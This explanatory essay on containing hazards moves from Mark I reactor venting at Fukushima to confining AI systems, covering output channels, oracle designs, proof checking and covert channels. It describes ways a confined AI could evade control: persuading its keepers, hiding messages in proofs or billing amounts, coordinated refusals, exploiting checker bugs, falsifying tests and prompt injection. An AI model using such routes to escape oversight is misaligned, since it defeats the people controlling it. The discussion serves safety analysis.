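The risk is greatest in small containments, such as the Mark I type that General Electric designed for many of its boiling water reactors. In a Mark I, a steel vessel around the reactor, called the drywell, is connected to the suppression chamber, a large steel ring half full of water. The water condenses steam from the drywell. When it gets too hot, it condenses steam less effectively and the pressure climbs.

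Many of these plants already had a way to vent, but it ran through sheet-metal ventilation ducts that could burst and fill the reactor building with hot, radioactive steam just when people needed to work there. NRC's *Containment Performance* says venting is important in accidents where a Mark I plant loses its long-term cooling, but that the ducts would greatly complicate the recovery. It recommends a hard pipe with valves that can withstand the pressure of a severe accident.

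Controlled venting can also keep the emergency cooling going by lowering the containment pressure gradually. If the pressure stays high, it can force shut the relief valves that keep the reactor's own pressure low, and low-pressure pumps then can't get water into the reactor. If the containment bursts, the hot water in the suppression chamber may boil so violently that the pumps fill with steam.

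Whether to vent is a choice between releases. Suppose $C_v$ is the harm from venting and $C_r$ is the harm if the containment ruptures. If venting lowers the chance of a rupture from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it reduces the expected harm when

$$C_v < (p_0 - p_1)\,C_r$$

If venting cuts the chance of a rupture from 50 to 10 percent, for example, it is worth doing as long as the vented gas does less than 40 percent of the harm that a rupture would. Operators can rarely know these numbers during an accident, but the formula helps explain why timing matters. Before the fuel fails, the steam is only slightly radioactive, so $C_v$ is small. A few hours later, $C_v$ may be very large.

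### Fukushima Daiichi

Units 1, 2 and 3 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant had Mark I containments with hard vent pipes. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off their power, the fuel in all three eventually overheated. The fuel's metal cladding reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which added to the pressure in the containments. By the early hours of 12 March, the pressure in Unit 1's containment was more than one and a half times its design value.

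Operators decided to vent Unit 1, but the valves on the vent line needed electricity or compressed air and had stayed closed when these failed. That is the right design if the main danger is a leak, but here the operators needed the valves open. Workers in protective gear opened one valve by hand in the dark. The team sent to open the next turned back because of high radiation. Others eventually found a portable air compressor, and the pressure fell at about 2:30 that afternoon, many hours after the decision to vent.

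Operators vented Unit 3 the next morning, though they had trouble keeping its valves open. Their pressure readings were also imperfect. TEPCO, which runs the plant, later examined measurements in which the pressure was up to 15 kilopascals (about 0.15 atmospheres) higher in the drywell than in the suppression chamber. It believes the drywell pressure should have been slightly lower, so at least one gauge was probably wrong. An error of that size would hardly have affected the decision to vent, but it makes it harder to work out afterwards where the gas went.

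As far as investigators can tell, Unit 2 never vented successfully. Its containment leaked instead, and Unit 2 probably caused a large share of the contamination on land. This is some evidence that failing to vent was worse than venting, but the reactors' accidents differed in other ways too.

The containments of Units 1 and 3 were vented, but they also leaked. Investigators think that heat and pressure opened gaps at seals, especially around the large bolted lid on top of the drywell. The lid's gasket was silicone rubber, which Sandia's engineers had found to fail at lower temperatures in steam than in dry gas. In earlier calculations for a blackout at Browns Ferry, a US plant with the same type of containment, the most likely leak was at the seals of the drywell's electrical penetrations. It occurred at a pressure about 30 percent below the failure pressure in an older study. Nobody has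 been able to inspect all of Fukushima's seals, so the exact leak paths there remain uncertain.

Hydrogen that leaked through the seals collected in the upper parts of the reactor buildings. It exploded in Unit 1 about an hour after the venting, and in Unit 3 two days later. Earlier venting could have reduced the pressure on the seals, but it would not have protected them from all the heat.

### Hydrogen in a reactor with no fuel

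On 15 March an explosion wrecked the building of Unit 4, which had been shut down for maintenance with all its fuel in a storage pool. Experts at first feared that the pool had boiled dry and that the fuel was making hydrogen, which would have meant a large release from a pool with no containment around it. Later inspection showed that the fuel was still under water.

The hydrogen had most likely come from Unit 3. The two reactors shared an exhaust stack, and their exhaust pipes joined upstream of it. When Unit 3 vented, some of the gas flowed backwards into the Unit 4 building. As evidence for this, TEPCO found that the filters on Unit 4's exhaust system were most contaminated at the end nearest the stack. If the radioactive gas had come from inside Unit 4, the filters nearest the building should have been the most contaminated.

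The valves in Unit 4's exhaust system opened when the power failed. Its designers had treated open as the safe position because the system is meant to filter the building's air after an accident. That was reasonable for Unit 4 alone, but the open valves let hydrogen in when a neighbouring reactor vented into the same pipework. The designers of Unit 3's vent had likewise provided a path out of Unit 3 without making sure that the gas could leave only through the stack.

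*Comments on the Fukushima Accident* (2013) asks whether, under some conditions, staff should put most of their effort into preventing a catastrophic failure of the containment and less into limiting damage to the core. At Fukushima, the same crews were trying to do both, with few working instruments and very little power. Opening a vent took time away from getting water into a reactor, although venting could also make it easier to pump the water in.

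### Openings with filters

A filtered vent is designed to release gas deliberately if it has to leave the containment, and to remove most of the dangerous material on the way out. In a common design, the gas passes through nozzles into a tank of water containing chemicals that trap iodine. Particles, including most of the caesium, stay in the water. The gas then goes through a fine metal-fibre filter and up a stack.

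Engineers describe the performance of such a filter by its decontamination factor:

$$DF = \frac{\text{amount of a substance entering the filter}}{\text{amount leaving it}}$$

A factor of 1,000 means that a thousandth gets through. Filtered vents can reach this for particles, but do less well with some chemical forms of iodine. For xenon the factor is about 1, so the filter does nothing. Nearly all the radioactivity that escaped at Three Mile Island was xenon and similar gases, so a filtered vent would have made little difference there, even if fitted to the right pipe. Caesium matters more for long-term harm, however, because it settles on the ground and can keep people from their homes for decades, while xenon disperses and decays within weeks.

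Venting a Mark I containment from the suppression chamber can remove some of the particles even without a filter, because the gas first bubbles through water. Gas vented directly from the drywell does not pass through that water, so *Comments on the Fukushima Accident* considers the value of an additional filtered vent for the drywell.

A filter makes venting less harmful, which lowers $C_v$, so venting becomes worthwhile at a smaller risk of rupture and operators have less reason to delay. Some Swedish designs also include a disc that bursts at a set pressure, so that venting can begin without electricity or anyone's decision. This avoids the trouble that Fukushima's crews had with their valves, but the containment will open by itself at that pressure, and someone must be able to close the line afterwards.

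The equipment adds hazards. Steam condenses in the tank's cold water, so the remaining gas contains a higher proportion of hydrogen and can become explosive if air gets in. The trapped fission products keep producing heat, which may eventually boil the water away. Designers fill the pipes with nitrogen to keep oxygen out, and make the tank large enough for the water to last until help arrives.

Sweden installed its first filtered vent at the Barsebäck plant in 1985. Other European countries added filters after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and Japan required them for boiling water reactors after Fukushima. In the United States, the NRC's staff recommended filtered vents for Mark I and the similar Mark II plants in 2012. Their cost-benefit calculations did not justify the expense, because severe accidents were so unlikely, but they argued that the calculations did not include the value of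 an extra layer of protection. In 2013 the commissioners who head the agency required vents that would work during a severe accident, but did not require filters, and in 2015 they dropped the proposed filter rule. US plants rely instead on adding water to the containment, which cools the melted fuel and can trap some of the particles before the gas reaches the vent.

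## The openings of a confined AI and what each is worth

The diameter of a pipe limits how much can leak through it. The openings of a confined AI have no common measure like this, because the harm an output can do depends largely on who or what receives it. A command to delete a database does nothing in a chat window, but it can do a lot of damage if a program passes it to the database. A list of these openings therefore has to include who or what receives the output from each.

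### Six openings

| Opening | Who or what acts on the output | What closing it costs | What misuse could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | The people who read them | All use of the AI, if it has no other opening | Anything the readers have the power to do |
| Code that runs outside | The computers that run it | Much of the AI's value for software work | The files, accounts and machines that the code can use |
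| Tool calls | The program behind each tool, such as an email service | The AI can advise but can't carry out the work | Whatever the tool controls, including money |
| Network access | Any server that responds | Current information and the use of websites | Strangers' computers, and people who don't know they are dealing with an AI |
| Training data for other models | The other model's training process | A cheap source of examples and of ratings of answers | The behaviour of every copy of the other model |
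| Maintainers' access | Engineers and their software | The ability to test, study or repair the AI | The enclosure's own controls |

Waiting to read an AI's answers until it has been shut down does not make them safe, even if the AI was entirely isolated while it ran. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that the AI might have written them to trick its readers into restarting it outside the enclosure.

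Tools differ greatly in how much access they give an agent. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes narrow tools, such as one that only sends a cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as one that controls a web browser or a whole computer. A general tool can combine openings that the table lists separately. An agent that operates a computer can often also run code, reach the network and write to people, so blocking one of these routes may achieve little.

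Openings also affect each other, because what comes in through one can lead the agent to misuse another. A web page can contain hidden instructions that an agent then follows, an attack known as prompt injection. Stein observes that the agent can act on them only if it also has a tool for acting, such as one that sends email. Reading the web is therefore much riskier for an agent that can also make payments.

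When an AI's output trains another model, an automatic process receives it, and there is usually too much data for anyone to read in full. The effects can spread widely because many agents may run on the trained model and share its faults.

Maintainers' access resembles a containment's airlock because staff need it to look after what is inside. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) say in *The AGI Containment Problem* that a debugger, the program engineers use to inspect running software, should show the AI's actual computation, not a version the AI has chosen to display. Ordinary debuggers were not built for hostile programs and may have flaws that let such a program break out. Babcock et al. advise great care even with log files if the AI is sufficiently intelligent.

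Maintainers can also take a copy of the AI out with them, since a model consists of its weights, which are numbers set in training and can be copied. *Guillotine* (2025) describes five security levels that Nevo and colleagues defined against such theft. From the second level up, the weights stay on servers, with no copies on personal devices. This makes theft harder but the engineers' work less convenient.

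### Usefulness and worst-case harm

A simple formulation makes the tradeoff more exact. Let $M$ be the set of outputs that the enclosure permits. The operators want the AI to work out something they don't know, which may have any of several values $s$, each with probability $p(s)$. An output $m$ then brings a benefit $u(m,s)$ and does harm $h(m,s)$. The usefulness and worst-case harm of the whole set are

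$$U(M) = \sum_s p(s)\,\max_{m \in M} u(m,s), \qquad H(M) = \max_{s}\,\max_{m \in M} h(m,s)$$

$U$ is calculated as if the AI always gives the best permitted output, and $H$ as if it always gives the worst. Adding outputs to $M$ can't lower either number, because the best output in the larger set is at least as good and the worst is at least as bad. Confinement works for a task if some $M$ gives enough $U$ with a tolerable $H$. The operators can't permit only the right answer, because they have to choose $M$ before they know which answer is right.

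Suppose a laboratory has 16 compounds, all safe to handle, and exactly one works as a catalyst. Each test takes a week. If the chemists test the compounds in random order, they need 8.5 weeks on average. The chemists let the AI name one compound to test first, so $M$ contains 16 names. A helpful AI names the right compound and saves 7.5 weeks on average. A hostile AI names a wrong one, after which the chemists try the other 15 in random order and need 9 weeks on average. $U$ is therefore 7.5 weeks and $H$ is half a week, provided the name has no effect outside the laboratory.

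That condition matters because $M$ has to include everything the enclosure actually lets through. Babcock and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI that learns to play *Super Mario Brothers* to get the highest possible score. Its intended outputs are seemingly harmless button presses, but human players have used bugs in the game to run their own code. A capable AI might do the same, break into the computer that runs the game, and look for still higher scores from there.

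If the operators want a microscopic machine that repairs damaged cells, and no human could design one, $M$ has to include designs that nobody fully understands. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) warns of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills". If every working design has a harmful version that passes the same checks, any $M$ that is useful enough also contains the harmful versions, and $H$ is as bad as the technology allows.

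Such twins may not always exist. Doctors already use some drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. But a trial reveals only the harm that appears while it lasts, and an AI that wanted to do harm could choose a design whose effects came later. This second task arguably has no acceptable $M$, but nobody has proved it.

The formulation also leaves out people who read the output and use it against the operators. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that advises both a defender and an attacker because it cannot tell them apart. One side's gain is the other's loss. In almost all such games, an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can find the best reply by solving a set of linear equations, which is probably much easier than solving the game unaided.

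Suppose the attacker can solve those equations and anything the defender can solve. Mattsson and colleagues prove that, in this case, an AI that gives the defender enough help in every game also gives the attacker enough help in every game, even if the AI has perfectly good intentions.

In some cases, though, the AI can help by withholding part of what it knows. Mattsson and colleagues give an example with four equally likely situations. Two favour the defender if both sides know about them, and two favour the attacker. The defender wins half the time whether the AI reveals everything or nothing, but three quarters of the time if it reveals only the two favourable situations. In this example, removing outputs from $M$ gives the defender a better result than revealing everything.

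Operators can also choose who receives the output. Mattsson and colleagues note that developers initially give only approved parties access to some of their most advanced models. This keeps the output useful to defenders, as long as the developers can recognise them.

### The argument that a safe AI is a useless one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the strictest view of confinement. They have long argued that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably destroy humanity. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that an AI can easily be kept from affecting the world, for example by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete. But they call such an AI "safe, but useless", because the same confinement would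 prevent it from curing cancer.

They then suppose that the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, whose job is to obtain miraculous new technology from it. No human could invent this technology, so Alice almost certainly has to carry out many steps that she doesn't understand, which in effect lets the AI act physically through her.

This argument holds even if Alice is not gullible and breaks no rules, which makes it stronger than the more familiar worry that an AI would talk its way out. Yudkowsky tested that worry by playing a confined AI in text conversations with people who would earn $10 if they refused to release it. According to Armstrong, Yudkowsky won three of five games. Five games with one persuader are weak evidence about AI. A more stubborn gatekeeper also would not solve Alice's problem, because she is only doing her job.

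Yudkowsky's earlier essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives two reasons why checking the plans first would not be enough. The real world is too complicated for people to foresee the effects of an AI's outputs, and no output that people can check is powerful enough to save the world. The second claim concerns an extremely ambitious task, so it could be true even if many smaller tasks had safe outputs. Yudkowsky considers aligning AI possible in principle, but doubts that people will manage it in time without the chance to fail and try again.

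Yudkowsky and Soares also claim more broadly that an AI can use any channel through which it affects the world to do things people don't want. This implies that $H(M)$ is above zero for any useful $M$. But the harm can be tolerable, as in the catalyst example, where it is half a week's work. The argument is convincing for inventions beyond human understanding, but much less so for tasks whose results people can test cheaply and safely.

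Schroeder de Witt (2026) similarly concludes in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that operators can reduce the leakage of secrets but can't eliminate it while keeping the system useful. Schroeder de Witt adds that the skills that make agents valuable, such as planning and writing software, also help them build covert channels. If so, the worst-case harm from an opening may grow as the AI improves, even if nobody widens the opening.

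### The case for partial confinement

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a more limited kind of AI, called an Oracle AI, that acts on the world only by answering questions. In the 2013 paper, Armstrong accepts much of the pessimistic case, agreeing that an Oracle could manipulate its keepers or become so important to the economy that nobody would dare turn it off.

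Armstrong still thinks the box is worth having. An AI with access to a factory would have countless ways to escape physically, and a well-designed box would leave it only persuasion and trickery. If the operators only want answers, the box lowers $H$ considerably and $U$ only a little. They can also add other controls. But Armstrong calls the overall results "generally discouraging" and doesn't consider physical confinement sufficient by itself.

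A second argument is that an Oracle's aims are easier to specify than an independent AI's. Groups with opposed values would give an independent AI very different goals, but Armstrong expects them all to agree that a safe Oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. They would still disagree about which questions to ask it, but a developer wouldn't have to settle every moral dispute before building an Oracle.

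Babcock and colleagues want to confine an AI only to test it. This makes their case stronger, because the useful output is knowledge about the AI itself, and a few reliable measurements might be enough. Even if the AI never cures a disease while confined, testing could show its developers that they shouldn't release it.

The AI might falsify its tests. Babcock and colleagues also warn that it may be unsafe to run the tests needed to find out whether testing is safe. They propose limiting the damage from a bad result with several different barriers, and using the time gained to develop AI that doesn't need a container.

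*Containment Verification* (2026) offers a newer version of partial confinement. It uses a mathematical proof that the software at the boundary lets through only actions that a written policy allows. A more capable AI can't get a forbidden action past that boundary unless the policy's formal description has a gap or the running software differs from it. This is an advantage over a human gatekeeper, whom a more capable AI might persuade more easily. But the proof covers only which actions pass, so a policy that allows text also allows the instructions that Alice follows.

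These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a superintelligence that invents things nobody understands, while Babcock and colleagues want to study an AI whose abilities are still uncertain. Confinement could be hopeless for the first purpose and still worthwhile for the second. It is unclear whether developers would be content with the tasks that confinement allows.

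### How far developers have opened the enclosure

Yudkowsky and Soares think they would not, and point out that companies already connect their AIs to the internet, let them run code and give them access to people's email. A study by Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to outside software, from November 2024 to February 2026. It sorts them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the AI.

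Action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of use over those 16 months. Stein estimates use from downloads, which don't show how often an agent called a tool. But users seem to prefer the wider openings. General tools, such as those that control a browser, were 14 percent of the tools available but 45 percent of downloads. Most action tools support work with moderate stakes, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are growing quickly.

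AI also helps make the openings. Developers publish tools in packages called servers. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 percent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 percent in February 2026. Stein counted only clearly labelled assistance, so the true shares are probably higher.

The gains from greater freedom can be large. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that between August and December 2025, the coding agent Claude Code doubled its success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Greater freedom may not have caused the improvement, since better models could explain both changes, but the staff had little reason to reduce the agent's freedom.

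Users also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40 percent. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so many are probably still watching. Among Anthropic's business customers and other outside developers, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, where mistakes are likely to be harder to spot.

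Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that the autonomy that makes agents useful also creates new risks, because agents with less supervision have more room to misread what a user wants. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Claude, which classified the calls, judged only 0.8 percent of the actions to be irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

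## Narrowing the output to short answers and checkable proofs

Developers have mostly widened the openings of their AIs, but some researchers have asked how narrow an opening can be before the AI stops being useful. The chemists who let an AI name one of 16 compounds used a narrow one. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for a question-answering AI, or oracle. It assumes that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, aims to escape, and could send at least one message that would secure its release. The low-bandwidth oracle limits the AI to a few possible answers. The counterfactual oracle allows any answer but gives the AI nothing to gain by manipulating its readers.

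### A short list of answers

A low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a fixed list. If the list has $k$ answers, each choice carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, so the limit is one bit for a yes-or-no answer and five bits for a list of 32. The operators leave out any answer that might lead to the AI's release. They can also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that.

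Suppose some investors want to know which of 32 companies' shares will do best over the next week. The AI names a company and the investors act on the answer. A week later they rank all 32 companies by performance. If the named company has rank $r$, the AI's reward is

$$R = \frac{k - r}{k - 1}$$

The AI earns 1 for naming the best company, about 0.74 for the ninth best and 0 for the worst. Guessing at random would earn 0.5 on average. The episode ends once the AI receives its reward, and nothing that happens later affects it.

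The AI gets this reward whether it predicts the winner or creates it. If it names an obscure company and investors rush to buy, the price may rise enough to put that company first. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the AI answers. The share question fails this test if enough people follow the AI's advice.

Some questions have no obvious measure of success. To find a promising research project, for example, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the AI's choice alongside another project picked at random. The AI's reward then depends on how much better judges rate its choice. Their opinion can be entirely subjective, so the operators don't have to define success in advance.

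The design can also fail if an AI cares about its total reward over many questions, because it could then send a dangerous message in harmless pieces. Each reward therefore has to depend on a single episode. Separate AIs could also split a dangerous message between them. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask one AI for the first five bits and another for the last five. That is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each AI can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if it gets them released.

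Even an answer with no hidden message can have unwanted effects. Armstrong's earlier paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, considers an AI that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" and warns that it could still push human development in a direction it chooses.

### Answers that nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads them. Suppose the operators ask for the price of a share in three months' time. After the AI answers, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually, the system gives the AI a reward of zero and shuts it down before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits three months, looks up the actual price and rewards the AI for accuracy.

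If $E$ is the event that the answer stays hidden, the reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F,o), \qquad S(F,o) = -(F-o)^2$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if $E$ happens and 0 if it doesn't. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, which means that the AI gets its highest expected score by reporting the average price it really expects. If $E$ has probability $q$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E]$$

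This is greatest when $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the price the AI expects if nobody reads its answer.

For instance, the AI might assign equal probability to prices of $40 and $60 if its answer stays hidden. An answer of $50 then has an expected squared error of 100, compared with 200 for $60 and 1,700 for $10. People who read a forecast of $10 might panic and drive the price down to $10, but the AI would gain nothing from being right, because its reward is zero whenever people read the answer.

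The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The experiment confirms that training with this reward produces the intended forecast. It doesn't test whether the reward restrains a capable AI, because this network had no means of manipulating anyone.

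The design fails if the AI can influence the scoring system or the random draw. The squared-error rule gives it a motive to influence the draw, since it receives no penalty when people read the answer. Asking a second oracle the same question when the first answer is hidden would also be a mistake, because the first AI might then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. The questions must have outcomes that the system can measure. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, the operators must test the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden.

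Both designs assume that the AI pursues the reward its designers defined and has no goals that extend beyond the episode. If training has given a low-bandwidth oracle some other goal, it may give wrong answers, but it still has to choose them from the list. A counterfactual oracle with another goal is more dangerous because it can send its readers a persuasive message of any length.

### One bit about a theorem

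A provability oracle relies on the fact that people can trust a valid proof without trusting whoever wrote it. People choose a mathematical statement, the AI tries to prove it, and a simple program checks every step. The program releases 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and nobody sees the proof itself. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky and others, takes its name from the standard axioms of set theory. In the dialogue, the operators also destroy the checker with thermite after each use.

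In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano gave a reason for hiding the proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, could be valid and still contain a coded threat that tricked its readers into giving the AI more influence. His filter therefore releases only one bit, always after exactly ten minutes, so that the AI can't signal through its timing.

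A result of 0 can mean that the statement is false, that the proof is too hard to find, or that the AI refused to give it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022) calls such refusals a potentially fatal obstacle, because an AI could withhold answers to steer people towards different questions.

Christiano also described a way to recover a proof through one-bit verdicts. The operators ask whether the AI can find a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until the answer is yes. They then ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and work out the remaining bits in the same way, using a new AI for each question. If every AI does its best, the operators end up with the shortest proof, and the AIs can't influence which proof that is. A faster version would need about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. However, readers objected that the AIs might coordinate without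 communicating, each pretending not to find a harmless proof until only a harmful one was left. Christiano later added a note that the scheme doesn't work at all.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests a partial remedy called an interactive proof, in which the checker asks the AI unpredictable questions. In principle, this lets the AI convince the checker that no shorter proof exists, so the operators no longer have to trust the AI when it answers "no". The AI could still refuse to take part, and the extra computation might make the method impractical.

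### The objection that it would be useless

The sceptical speaker in the Arbital dialogue agrees that a provability oracle might be safe, but calls it useless. When the other speaker proposes asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, the sceptic asks how that would save the world, meaning something as large as protecting humanity from other superintelligent AIs. Arbital's *Boxed AI* applies the same standard and finds no known way to meet it by learning that theorems chosen in advance have proofs.

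The sceptic reasons that researchers in AI alignment seldom know exactly which theorem they need, and that most of their work is thinking of the theorems. A provability oracle might therefore have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades, but alignment by only a week or a month. The AI could suggest theorems itself, but that would again give it a wide output channel, through which it might slip a harmful trick into the design of future AIs.

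### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The dialogue's example became real on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language with a small program, called the kernel, that checks every logical step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

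The certification covered four points: the statement was the right one, the code compiled, it proved that exact statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, where experts had vetted it. Claude therefore could not choose the question, which is also a requirement for a provability oracle.

The verdict is useful even to people who never look at the proof. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption. A verdict is much less useful when people already know the answer. Claude agents also wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, but mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*,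 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate project to put that proof into Lean, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

One bit of output can be very useful to mathematicians, as the sceptic had already accepted. But knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true doesn't make a dangerous AI easier to control, so it doesn't answer the objection about larger events.

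The episode is also not evidence that a provability oracle would be safe, because nobody limited Claude's output to one bit. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge worked with Claude for months and guided it repeatedly. Anyone can also download the whole proof.

### The text behind the verdict

The proof text is far longer than the verdict. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, provides it as a 7.7-gigabyte compressed file, or about 62 billion bits. Much of this length was optional. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge acknowledged that the code contained many unnecessary developments. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions that prove the same results, one in about 300,000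 lines and the other in about 76,000. A strategic sender could use this freedom in how the proof is written to hide a message, and Lean would still accept the proof because it checks only the logic. There is no reason to think Claude did so here.

Mathematicians still want to read the proof, because they can't learn from the verdict why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein (2026) wrote an unfinished 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't yet prove them. Such a guide is also AI output that people read, so it opens a second wide channel.

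Checking a proof can also put the computer at risk. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that because Lean is a general-purpose programming language, malicious code in a proof could destroy files or interfere with the check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran their final checks on an export of the proof that contains only data.

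In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI, because no AI can prove a falsehood and proofs take little computation to check. Sutherland's fastest check of the full proof, for example, took just over three minutes on a large computer. However, an AI may find a flaw in a checker that makes it accept an invalid proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let an invalid proof through in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Sutherland compiled Alpöge's code with that version, so the agreement of independently written checkers is much better evidence than the compilation alone.

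In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that AI agents are very good at finding such flaws. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that its rules can't lead to a contradiction, provided set theory is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision, so the same family of AI models produced both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers. This is less worrying because the Lean and Mathlib communities also used checkers from other developers.

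### Beyond pure mathematics

A narrow verdict is useful only if people know exactly what it is about, which can be difficult even in mathematics. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all the numbers to be zero. Nobody could prove that version, so people would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that made a theorem easier to prove would be worse, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would pass the check.

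Buzzard also looked at the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. In another case, an AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. An AI that writes the definitions partly determines what is being proved, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully.

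Outside pure mathematics, checkable proofs are promising for software. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that a Google DeepMind team used AI agents to prove that the compiled encryption code in the messaging app Signal matches its specification. The agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to check the program's instructions. People already had the program, so a simple yes was useful to them, and they didn't have to run anything new designed by the AI. This weakens the claim that narrow verdicts are useless, although verifying an app's encryption is still a long way from saving the world. People also have to check the specification, because the agents helped to draft it.

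A one-bit answer is usually not enough for a new invention, since it can confirm that a design for a cell-repairing machine exists but can't supply the design. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests describing such machines mathematically and extracting designs that meet the description, but leaves open whether anyone could write the description. Formal descriptions are also hard to write in medicine and public policy, where a proof about a model of the world is only as reliable as the model. Low-bandwidth and counterfactual oracles need only an outcome that somebody can judge, not a formal description, but they can't guarantee that an answer is true.

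| Design | Bits released | Tasks served | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth oracle | At most $\log_2 k$ per answer | Choosing among known options when people can judge the result | Self-fulfilling answers; harmless answers that become dangerous together |
| Counterfactual oracle | No fixed limit | Forecasts that a machine can score later | An AI with other goals; interference with the scoring or the draw |
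| Provability oracle | 1 per theorem, if the timing is fixed | Settling a precise statement, or checking an existing program against its specification | A wrong statement; a faulty checker; refusals that steer the next question |
| Proof recovered through verdicts | 1 per question, adding up to the whole proof | Finding a proof or design that meets a formal description | AIs that coordinate their refusals; a description that permits harmful designs |
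| Published proof text | About 62 billion for the first Riemann proof, compressed | Understanding a proof and reusing its methods | Hidden messages; code that attacks the checking computer |

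## Measuring an information leak in bits

The number of bits in an output, whether a one-bit verdict or a whole proof, is the most information an AI could smuggle out in it. Computer scientists developed this measure for ordinary programs, starting from a problem that Butler Lampson described in 1973.

### The bill that leaks

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data that the program's owner must not learn. The customer can complain if the service returns wrong results, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

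The customer can stop the service from sending messages or leaving files where the owner can read them. But the owner has to receive a bill, and the service can hide data in the amount. Suppose it prepares tax returns for about $50. If nobody would question the number of cents, the service can choose among 100 amounts and could use the cents to send the owner the customer's age. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that stopping it completely would take further measures.

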